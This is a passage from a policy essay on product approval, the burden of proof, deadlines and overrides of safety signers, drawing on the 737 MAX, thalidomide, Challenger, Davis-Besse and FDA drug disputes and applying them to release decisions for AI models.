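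Elwell acknowledged in May 2019 that MCAS should have counted as a safety-critical system. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations that the Transportation Department's inspector general made in 2021, and said it had already made substantial progress, according to *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (Aviacionaldia, 2021). Boeing replied to the joint review in more general terms, saying it would work with the FAA on the recommendations (Polek, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

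Another possible cause is the decision to approve the MAX as a variant of a 1967 aircraft. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for changed aircraft, but that the rules worked for separate changes and not for the combined effect of many. Boeing also obtained an exception from the requirement for a modern alerting system, partly by arguing that it would cost too much. Such a system ranks simultaneous warnings by urgency, which might have helped both crews.

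However, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that approving the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The committee was probably right about MCAS, because a company can also underrate a fault or fail to report a change on a new design.

Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. According to Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), the inspector general's audit found that they had followed the established process, but that gaps in FAA guidance led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. If so, punishing people who broke the rules would not have been enough, and Congress also had to change the rules.

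### Repairs to the aircraft and the law

Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leave the pilot with enough control to overcome it. The FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

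Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with support from both parties. The act gives the FAA a say over who becomes a representative and bans interference with representatives' work. It also addresses several of the failures on the MAX. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and the FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

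Under these rules, Boeing would have had to disclose MCAS and the changes to it, and the FAA would have had to look at the four-second assumption before it handed over the safety documents. It is less clear whether the FAA would have rejected the assumption, which came from its own guidance.

The law also banned the FAA from approving airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished the MAX-7 or MAX-10 by then, and Congress lifted the deadline for them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements across the MAX family.

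An expert panel created by the law reported on Boeing's safety culture in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through decisions about pay and the order of temporary layoffs.

### How Boeing lost and regained its authority

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors could then check for themselves whether each aircraft matched its approved design. This was a better response to the missing alert than to the failure to assess MCAS, which it did not directly address because the fault was in the design, not in individual aircraft.

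FAA inspectors could still miss defects. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight, although the FAA had been issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate for more than four years. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where an inspector at the end of production was unlikely to notice they were missing.

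In 2023 the FAA drew up a plan to give Boeing its authority back. The inspector general reportedly criticised the plan because it contained no objective criteria for deciding when Boeing was ready. Without them, it would have been hard to tell whether the FAA was restoring the authority because Boeing had improved or because FAA inspectors were busy.

In a trial that began on 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing signed off aircraft in alternating weeks, so the FAA could compare the two signers on aircraft from the same production lines. The FAA (2025) said that the arrangement would also free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that Boeing's employees could report problems without fear of retribution, which was a sensible use of inspectors after the panel accident.

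The comparison had limits. Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful during those months. The FAA announced that the two sets of findings were comparable, but its announcement did not include the figures or the size of difference that would have counted against Boeing. The trial also covered a fairly routine task, checking a finished aircraft against an approved design, so it could not test whether a representative with doubts about a new flight-control system would now report them to the FAA.

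The FAA nevertheless restored the power in full on 20 July 2026, and it continues to inspect Boeing's factories and audit its production.

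## Setting the burden of proof and the deadline

Acceptance criteria specify what the evidence must show, but not who must produce it or what happens if it is still missing at the deadline. A regulator that must prove danger, or object by a set date, protects the public much less than one that can withhold approval until it is convinced.

### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, Merrell could start selling the drug. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Kelsey later recalled at least one drug reaching the market this way.

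The 1938 law let the FDA refuse a drug that was unsafe or whose tests were inadequate to show that it was safe, so Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* slightly overstates the burden when it says that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to deny the application. But the agency had to offer the company a hearing before refusing, and it could postpone the deadline only to 180 days after the application, so a formal refusal took a lot of work in a short time.

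Kelsey found an easier method, which was to tell Merrell that its application was incomplete and ask for more evidence. This reset the clock. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that she did this several times. She had good reasons to ask, because Merrell had sent too few reports from doctors, and most of those were testimonials. Warsh (2018) points out that Kelsey worked with a team of chemists and pharmacologists who also found serious deficiencies, although popular accounts often show her fighting the company alone. After British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, she asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy.

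Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses. It withdrew its application after doctors abroad, in late 1961, linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had been able to hold up approval without knowing about the defects, because she could keep asking for evidence of safety that Merrell didn't have.

The method depended on a stubborn reviewer who never missed a deadline. It also stopped only the sale of the drug, and Merrell had already given doctors millions of tablets "for research purposes", as WETA notes. The FDA later counted 17 American children with defects caused by thalidomide. An AI rule that covered only public launches could fail in the same way if a developer first gave a model to thousands of "testers".

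Global Health NOW describes how the tragedy abroad led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962. A company now needed the FDA to approve its drug and could no longer rely on the agency's silence. Under the old rule, Merrell could gain from a slow or confused exchange that used up the 60 days, but delay now cost a company sales, so it had a reason to send complete evidence quickly.

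The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and blamed the law. The number also fell in Britain, though by less, so the law probably explains only part of the US decline. But patients who go without a useful drug are much harder to count than patients injured by a bad one, and a regulator that can keep a drug off the market by doing nothing has little reason to count the patients who go without.

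### Clocks that don't release the drug

Congress has dealt with slow reviews mainly by paying for more reviewers. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return commits to review goals. It aims to decide on 90 percent of applications for new kinds of drug within 10 months, or within six months for drugs that might be a major advance. These periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review. If the FDA misses the date, the company and Congress can complain, but the drug stays off the market.

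If an application falls short, the FDA sends a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies and, where possible, ways to fix them. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. A resubmission starts a new review, normally of two months for small corrections and six for large ones. Kelsey's requests for more data had much the same effect, but the modern letter also gives the company a definite answer that it can challenge.

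A deadline can influence a decision even if missing it doesn't automatically release the product. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that companies later withdrew drugs for safety reasons more often if the FDA had approved them in the last two months before its deadline. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main finding. Officials in a hurry may approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned, but drugs that are harder to assess may also take longer to review and have more safety problems.

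The FDA still lets silence count as permission for a drug's first trial in people, which a company can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. This default is easier to defend than the 1938 rule, because a first trial involves a few dozen people under close medical supervision and the FDA can stop it at any time.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The burden of proof can shift without any change in the rules. Before each space shuttle flight, NASA's contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready. Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket boosters, which had rubber O-rings in the joints between sections to seal in hot gas. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (-3°C) at Cape Canaveral for Challenger's launch the next morning. On earlier flights, the seals had never been colder than 53°F (12°C).

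The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the telephone conference held the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. Their main evidence was that hot gas had got past the first seal on a flight at 53°F and left thick black soot. NASA officials replied that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought the colder joint looked much worse, but he had no data to quantify his concern when asked.

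George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the advice of the contractor, Thiokol. Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice, as long as it stuck to its recommendation.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. According to an engineer's account published by the Online Ethics Center, Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol's managers returned to the call and recommended launching. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven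 people on board.

Lund told the commission that NASA had always made Thiokol defend its claim to be ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would all fail, because five held even on Challenger's last flight.

Thiokol had no new test results when it changed its mind, though Mason said the managers gave more weight to an old test in which a seal had held with large pieces cut out of it. Nobody had data showing whether the seals would work at 26°F. That was a good reason not to fly if Thiokol had to show that the seals were safe, but it became a reason to fly once Thiokol had to show that they were dangerous.

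Lund and Boisjoly gave this explanation after the disaster, and Lund had an obvious reason to stress NASA's part in his decision. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission also blamed poor communication. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections, and the commission thought they would probably have postponed if they had. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, notes that the commission's reading has dominated discussion of the accident ever since. But better communication would have helped only if the senior officials had treated missing evidence as a reason to wait.

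### A shutdown order that the NRC never issued

In 2001 operators of several American reactors found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran around a nozzle, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and drain the cooling water from the reactor. In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 plants most at risk to inspect by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November only the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had not agreed to a date that the agency accepted. Operators had found cracks in all six similar reactors from the same manufacturer.

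NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The head of the reactor office wrote that running past the deadline without an inspection was "unacceptable", and the agency's lawyers had no objection. The order went to the commissioners for information on 21 November. A few days later a senior manager called the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to ask whether it could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. The company offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned, to run it slightly cooler in the meantime and to take other precautions.

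The NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, later described how the staff decided. At a meeting on 28 November, they voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people voted for the order. The manager in charge then asked instead whether a nozzle was likely to blow out before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it wasn't, and the plant kept running.

In the first vote, someone could object because FirstEnergy hadn't shown its reactor was sound, but in the second, an objector had to predict an accident within a few weeks. The second question resembles the one Thiokol's engineers faced.

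When the reactor shut down, the inspection found cracks, and repair workers then found the cavity in the lid. Nobody at the NRC had been looking for corrosion on that scale. The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency seemed to have adopted an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof" before it would close a plant, although the law allowed it to do so if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. He also concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early.

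The commissioners rejected most of this in a public reply in January 2003. They said that an order did not require absolute proof and that safety had come first. They agreed that the staff, who took a year to document their reasons, should have done so sooner. They added that the nozzle cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about at the time.

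The commissioners were right that the staff had judged the nozzles correctly. But an inspection can find problems that nobody has thought of, and the staff gave that no weight. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the NRC's risk estimate had left out corrosion. Even without corrosion, the estimated extra chance of core damage during the delay was 1 in 200,000, ten times what the agency's guidance would normally accept for a temporary relaxation of the rules. NRC officials replied that they had allowed higher risks at other plants for short periods.

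GAO called the NRC's position a "Catch-22". The NRC wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown, and the only way to get that proof was to shut the reactor down and look. FirstEnergy controlled most of the evidence. In 2006 the company admitted that its employees had made false statements to the NRC while arguing to delay the shutdown, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

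The deadline made the order harder to defend. Staff had chosen 31 December because it gave the plants time to book scarce inspectors and equipment. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be more dangerous on 5 January, the staff had no good answer. Almost any deadline is open to this objection, since a few more days rarely add much risk. By then the staff were defending the date, though they could have replied that FirstEnergy had already had five months to show that its reactor was safe.

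### How Britain puts the burden on the operator

British nuclear law puts the burden of proof on the operator of a reactor, who must write a safety case and keep it up to date. Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics argued that following design rules did not make companies examine their own risks thoroughly enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can name stages that the operator may not pass without its written permission, such as starting construction, loading fuel or restarting after a long maintenance shutdown. At each stage, the operator has to argue that the next step is safe, and the ONR's specialists examine the most important parts of the argument. The operator has to wait for permission even if the ONR does not respond.

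A company can also bear the burden of proof in court. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a company must do whatever is reasonably practicable to protect people. If the government prosecutes it for doing too little, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

In March 2018 the energy company EDF shut down one of the two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland to inspect its graphite core. It estimated that the core had about 370 cracks of a particular kind, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. To restart the reactor, EDF had to show in a new safety case that the control rods would still drop into a cracked core, even in an earthquake, while the ONR never had to show that the reactor would fail. The ONR gave permission to restart in August 2020, for only about six months of operation.

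The ONR had the easier decision, because EDF had found its cracks while FirstEnergy's were only suspected. The decision was also expensive, because a large power station lost one of its reactors for almost two and a half years and the core may have been safe throughout. In November 2025 a taskforce set up by the British government and led by the economist John Fingleton argued that nuclear regulation had become too slow, costly and cautious.

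### The NRC's 18-month limit

The United States has gone further in setting deadlines. The executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to write rules setting an 18-month deadline for a final decision on an application to build and run a new reactor, and a 12-month deadline for one to keep an old reactor running. The deadlines can be extended if the applicant is at fault. The order also required the agency to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it charges applicants.

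If the NRC missed its deadline, it would therefore lose income, but the applicant would still have no licence. This is much safer than the 1938 drug rule. The main risk, which Carpenter and his colleagues described, is that officials short of time will settle their doubts in the applicant's favour. Political pressure on the regulator would make that more likely.

By late 2026 the order had led to the new optional licensing route, proposals to rewrite the older ones, and the hearing rules with strict deadlines that apply from December. The agency was also working faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally scheduled. TerraPower had applied before the order, so the order can't explain all of the improvement. The agency also gave the order priority when federal funding lapsed. According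 to a notice on the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it stopped normal operations but kept working on the tasks in the order, alongside its critical safety functions.

No reactor has yet completed the whole process under the new time limits and begun operating, so it is too early to know whether faster reviews miss more safety problems.

### What silence should mean for an AI model

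If the signer has not decided on a substantially more capable model by the deadline, the release should stay on hold. If a missed deadline counted as approval, a developer could get its model released by answering questions slowly, and an understaffed signer would approve models by accident. Needing a signature also gives the developer a strong reason to produce good evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly argues that approval before sale is potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate drugs, because companies then have the most to gain by complying, and that AI has no equivalent approval step.

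The same report doubts that drug-style approval would work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list every harm in advance. This is a serious objection to making developers prove that a model is harmless. That would be as hopeless as asking Thiokol's engineers to prove that the seals would fail. The developer should instead have to give reasonable assurance against a list of specific harms, such as help with biological weapons. If the tests are ambiguous or the developer runs out of time to finish them, it hasn't met the burden and can't launch the model yet.

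Small updates could have the opposite default. If a new version passes fixed tests that the signer agreed in advance, the developer could release it after, say, five working days unless the signer objects. This is close to the rule for drug trials and is reasonable for the same reason, which is that the step can be reversed. If something goes wrong, the developer can go back to the previous version. This default should never apply to open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them once they are released.

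Developers release models every few weeks, so a long review would overlap with many others. If five developers each submitted a model every six weeks, six-month reviews would leave the signer with about 22 under way at any time, compared with three or four if reviews took four weeks. With enough staff, the signer could complete six-month reviews as fast as new models arrived, but every model would reach the public six months late, and some would already be out of date.

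Four weeks is probably enough to run tests for known dangers on a model that the signer's staff already understand. It is too short to discover how people will misuse the model over a year, or to investigate an unexpected result. The signer could deal with the risk of misuse by approving a limited release, as the ONR did at Hunterston, and extending it after a few months if nothing serious happened. It also needs a way to pause the deadline while it investigates an unexpected result.

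That power needs limits too. Kelsey used her requests well, but an official who disliked a company could keep making requests to block it forever without giving a reason. The clock could start when the file is complete and stop only while the developer is answering a written question. At the deadline, the signer would have to approve the model or refuse it in a letter listing the deficiencies. The developer could then correct them or appeal. A signer who missed the deadline would owe a public explanation, and the model would not launch by default.

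A developer could shorten the wait by sending evidence earlier, as the company behind the Vogtle reactor did during construction. A signer could examine a model's tests, safeguards and early versions during training. The finished model would still need its own tests, because the last weeks of training can give it abilities the earlier versions didn't have.

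## Protecting the signer and limiting overrides

A signer can give way under pressure even with clear criteria and the burden of proof in their favor. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice in about half an hour. An employer can also apply pressure slowly, by cutting the signer's staff, delaying a promotion, or waiting for the signer to retire and appointing someone more agreeable.

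Banning interference with signers helps, and Congress did so for Boeing's representatives in 2020. But a representative who gets a small pay rise after refusing to sign can rarely prove that the refusal was the reason, and some respondents to Boeing's 2016 survey were worried about even reporting pressure. A signer also needs a boss and a budget outside the project, some protection from dismissal, and a way to take an objection higher. If someone overrules the signer, there should be a written record of who did it and why.

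### NASA's technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could harm the shuttle, but foam had come off on many earlier flights and managers had kept launching. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for better pictures of the wing, but managers cancelled the request.

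The same managers were responsible for the launch schedule and could waive safety requirements that got in its way. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board that investigated the Columbia accident, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority with control over the technical requirements and every waiver. Its other duties would include deciding what counted as an anomaly and checking for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

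The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cared about funding because NASA already had safety staff, but the shuttle programme paid for much of their work. The board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, since the Challenger investigators had criticised a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left without enough people, independence or authority.

NASA set up the new authority in its chief engineer's office. A task group that monitored the repairs judged, in a report on SpaceRef, that this met the intent of the recommendation because it took technical requirements out of the programme managers' direct control. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank, though it missed the spacecraft. An independent signer can stop managers from waiving a known requirement, but can still miss a hazard that everyone else has missed.

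In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, refused to support the next shuttle launch because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections in the flight's readiness documents but did not try to block the launch, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin said publicly that he was accepting a risk to the shuttle but not to the crew.

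The shuttle landed safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since a launch with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster will usually succeed. His decision was still much better than the one in 1986, because he had heard the objections himself, he gave his reasons, and everyone knew the decision was his.

NASA now has separate engineering, safety and health authorities, and the projects they check don't fund them. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, the dispute goes up both chains of command, as far as the administrator if necessary. When a decision puts lives at risk, the people who will face the danger must also formally agree to it.

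### How regulators handle dissent among their staff

NRC staff have two formal ways to disagree with the agency. An employee who helps to write or review a draft document can file a non-concurrence, which NRC guidance describes as a way to make sure decision-makers hear and consider a differing view. Once the agency has settled its position, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel then studies the objection and advises a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal that decision.

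Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this second route in 2013. He argued that the owner had not shown, as its licence required, that the plant's safety equipment could withstand an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed with him, and in 2014 the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal. Peck got a hearing and a written answer but had no power to stop the plant, which kept running throughout.

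Few people use these routes. According to NRC figures, staff filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with thousands of employees. Either the staff settle most disputes informally or they are afraid to file. In an internal review, the NRC collected employees' complaints about the system and drafted changes to address the most common ones. Former commissioners and staff were still discussing how to improve the system at a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

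*Equal Voice* (2025), the procedure for making decisions and settling disputes at the FDA's drug centre, gives reviewers stronger rights. A decision-maker who disagrees with a team of specialists must explain why and give them enough notice to take the matter higher. A reviewer can file a written dispute statement, which nobody may alter or remove from the file, and can appeal one level at a time up to the centre's director. In urgent cases, a panel that includes a member from the reviewer's list of candidates has up to 35 working days to advise the director. The procedure also forbids retaliation.

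Its rule that whoever decides a formal appeal also becomes the signer would be worth copying almost anywhere. A senior official can then overrule a reviewer but can't make the reviewer sign the result.

The procedure is weakest when the director is a party to the dispute. A reviewer can appeal to the commissioner's office, but when one did so in 2016, the formal review covered only whether the director had followed a fair process.

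### The approval of eteplirsen

In 2015 Sarepta Therapeutics applied to sell eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This genetic disease destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them in their teens, twenties or thirties. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. Eteplirsen was supposed to help about 13 percent of them make a shortened version of it.

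Sarepta wanted accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a laboratory measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. Everyone accepted dystrophin as the measurement, so the dispute was about how much dystrophin was enough.

The main study had only 12 patients. Sarepta first reported large increases in dystrophin, but the results looked much less impressive when three pathologists reread the images without knowing which patient or date each one came from. After 180 weeks, the boys had on average 0.93 percent of the normal amount. In a second study, the average increase was between 0.22 and 0.32 percent of normal. According to BioPharma Dive, Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have signed the decision, thought patients would need about 10 percent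 to benefit.

In April 2016 the FDA's advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. The two patient representatives and the consumer representative were among the six who voted for it. The review team unanimously recommended rejecting the drug, and Unger and his superior agreed. Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, overruled them all. Unger told her that, as far as he knew, no director had ever overruled both a review team and a committee on whether a drug worked.

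Woodcock argued that regulators worry too much about approving useless drugs and too little about rejecting useful ones. Patients bear most of the harm from a wrong rejection, and for a fatal disease that harm can be extreme. She acknowledged serious flaws in the main study but did not want to hold them "against the patients". She also pointed out that the FDA had set up accelerated approval expecting to tolerate more uncertainty at first and to be wrong sometimes.

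Unger appealed, and Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the board that reviewed how the centre had handled the dispute. Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, reported that Unger had had an adequate chance to argue his case. But before the reviewers had finished their draft reviews, Woodcock had told them that she intended to approve the drug. By the time she circulated her reasons, most of them saw no point in objecting. The board feared that she had discouraged scientific debate. She had also told the board that Sarepta, the drug's maker, "needed to be capitalized", which is not evidence that the drug works.

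The board pointed out that nobody had formally reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and that Woodcock, the only person to weigh them, had ruled in her own favour. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint a panel to do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock. He said overruling a centre director would be appropriate only if the evidence could not support the decision, and CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* reports that he thought it would be wrong for a political appointee to change Woodcock's. He asked Woodcock about her remark on Sarepta's finances and concluded that she had based her decision on the science. The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016 and published the memos from both sides.

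Later evidence has not supported Woodcock's case. European regulators refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA wanted results from the confirmatory trial by 2021, but the trial was still running in 2024. In 2019 Unger's office rejected golodirsen, a similar drug from Sarepta, because of its risks, but the company appealed and a more senior official reversed the decision within months. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a trial of golodirsen and another related drug had missed its main goal. After nine years, patients still didn't know whether eteplirsen worked. Treatment cost around $300,000 a year at launch, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*.

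### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials early because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When more data were included, one trial showed that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 percent, while the other showed no benefit.

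In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members said no, none said yes and one was uncertain. The FDA's statisticians also opposed approval, but its neurology drugs office supported it. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Strictly speaking, this was not an override, because the committee only gives advice and the officials with the power to sign supported approval.

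The FDA's reason for approving the drug was a more serious problem than the lopsided vote. It used accelerated approval, on the grounds that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. Agency officials had told the committee that they were not using plaque removal as evidence of benefit, so the committee never voted on the argument behind the approval. Three members resigned in protest. Woodcock, by then the FDA's acting commissioner, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the agency's dealings with Biogen. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a single year, and found that the agency had not properly documented many of them.

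Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness, so nobody found out whether the drug worked. However, a 2022 trial of lecanemab, another antibody that clears plaques, showed 27 percent slower decline over 18 months. The benefit was small and came from a different drug, but it makes the FDA's reliance on plaque removal look more reasonable than it did in 2021.

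### The case for letting a senior official decide

Defenders of overrides argue that reviewers are experts on evidence but have no special authority over how much uncertainty a dying patient should accept. They say someone who can be held to account should weigh the lack of other treatments, the effect on future research and patients' wishes. A reviewer's career may also suffer more from approving a harmful drug than from rejecting a good one.

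This is a good argument for letting a senior official decide how much evidence to require. It's weaker when the official also disagrees with the specialists about what the evidence shows, as Woodcock did over the likely effect of a tiny increase in dystrophin. The official may also hear from only some of the people affected. Woodcock took reviewers to six to 12 meetings with patient groups, but nobody could invite the boys who would go through years of weekly infusions without benefiting. Borio noted that some of them would need a permanent catheter, and that an easy approval could discourage companies from developing better drugs.

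The decision was also less accountable than the argument suggests. Woodcock, a career official, made the value judgement. Califf, whom the president had appointed and the Senate had confirmed, declined to revisit it because he was a political appointee. An override needs one person who answers to the public and takes responsibility for the decision, as Griffin did in 2006.

### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

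An official who can overrule a signer may also answer to a superior with strong opinions, and overrides can restrict a product as well as release it. In July 2025 the FDA released documents showing that Vinay Prasad, then head of its vaccine centre, had overruled reviewers who wanted to approve two COVID-19 vaccines for wider groups of people. He limited approval to older people and those at higher risk because he thought the benefit to everyone else was too uncertain to justify even rare side effects.

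In May 2026 President Trump rebuked Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, for moving too slowly to approve flavoured vapes, and the agency approved some within days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump says FDA Commissioner Makary is out*. Makary resigned on 12 May. A source familiar with his thinking said that he "didn't want to sign off on something he doesn't believe in". An administration official said instead that the White House had lost patience with a long list of problems, according to Ya Libnan's *FDA commissioner Marty Makary quits* (2026). Drug companies had complained, however, that under Makary the agency itself habitually overruled career scientists, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary to resign, capping turbulent tenure*.

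The FDA still had no permanent commissioner at the end of November. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, when Republican senators wavered, and then named Sara Brenner as the second acting commissioner since May, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). An acting head lacks Senate confirmation and is easy to replace. Criteria can also change with the person in charge. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Brenner's predecessor told Congress in July that certain policies Makary had published in medical journals were not official.

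The president's control over the NRC became more formal in February 2025, when an order required it and other independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review. After Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the commission in June, a White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". A government lawyer had reportedly told NRC officials that they would have to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the energy or defence departments had already tested.

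The administration mainly argues that officials use the president's power, so they should answer to the president voters chose. In its May 2025 order on the NRC, it also says that the agency protected Americans from remote risks while ignoring the harm from not building reactors, and that only two of the reactors the agency had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. At the FDA, the government says it is restoring scientific standards. FDA (2025), a staff guide that carries out an order on "Gold Standard Science", gives employees a way to report concerns, but the order puts a political appointee in charge of investigating alleged violations.

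The democratic argument is persuasive for general rules. Voters should have some control over how cautious a regulator is, and a president who wants looser criteria can propose them in public, for every company. But the argument does not justify pressing an official to approve a particular product. That kind of pressure can win favourable treatment for the president's friends, and the public can't tell whether the product met the criteria. If the accounts of the vape dispute are accurate, Trump applied this kind of pressure.

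### Who may override a launch veto

Signers for AI models will make mistakes too, so a company or a government will want some way to overrule them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a signer objects to 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. The signer would block 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the objections would be mistaken. If a chief executive then reviewed every objection and judged 80 percent of them correctly, whether the model was safe or dangerous, the executive would release 76 of the safe models but also nine of the dangerous ones. The number of dangerous models reaching the public would rise from five to 14, even though most of the objections were mistaken and the executive judged most of them correctly.

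The person who wants the launch should not be able to override the signer. Inside a company, the board could hold that power, and the signer should be able to address the directors in person so that no manager can soften the objection before it reaches them. If the signer is a public body, a developer should be able to appeal to a court or an independent panel with technical experts. A minister who could release one company's model would be tempted to decide on personal or political grounds, as a president might be when regulators review vapes.

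Overriding the signer in favour of caution should be much easier. A chief executive, a board or a regulator should each be able to hold back a model that the signer has approved, because they can lift the hold the next day, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Holds still have drawbacks, especially if they delay a fix for a dangerous flaw, so each should come with written reasons and a date for review.

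Whoever releases a model over a signer's objection should sign the release themselves, as the FDA's procedure requires, and publish their reasons next to the signer's. They could leave out details that would help an attacker. NASA could ask its astronauts to accept the risk of a flight, but a developer can't ask everyone a dangerous model might harm, so the public should at least be able to find out that someone objected.

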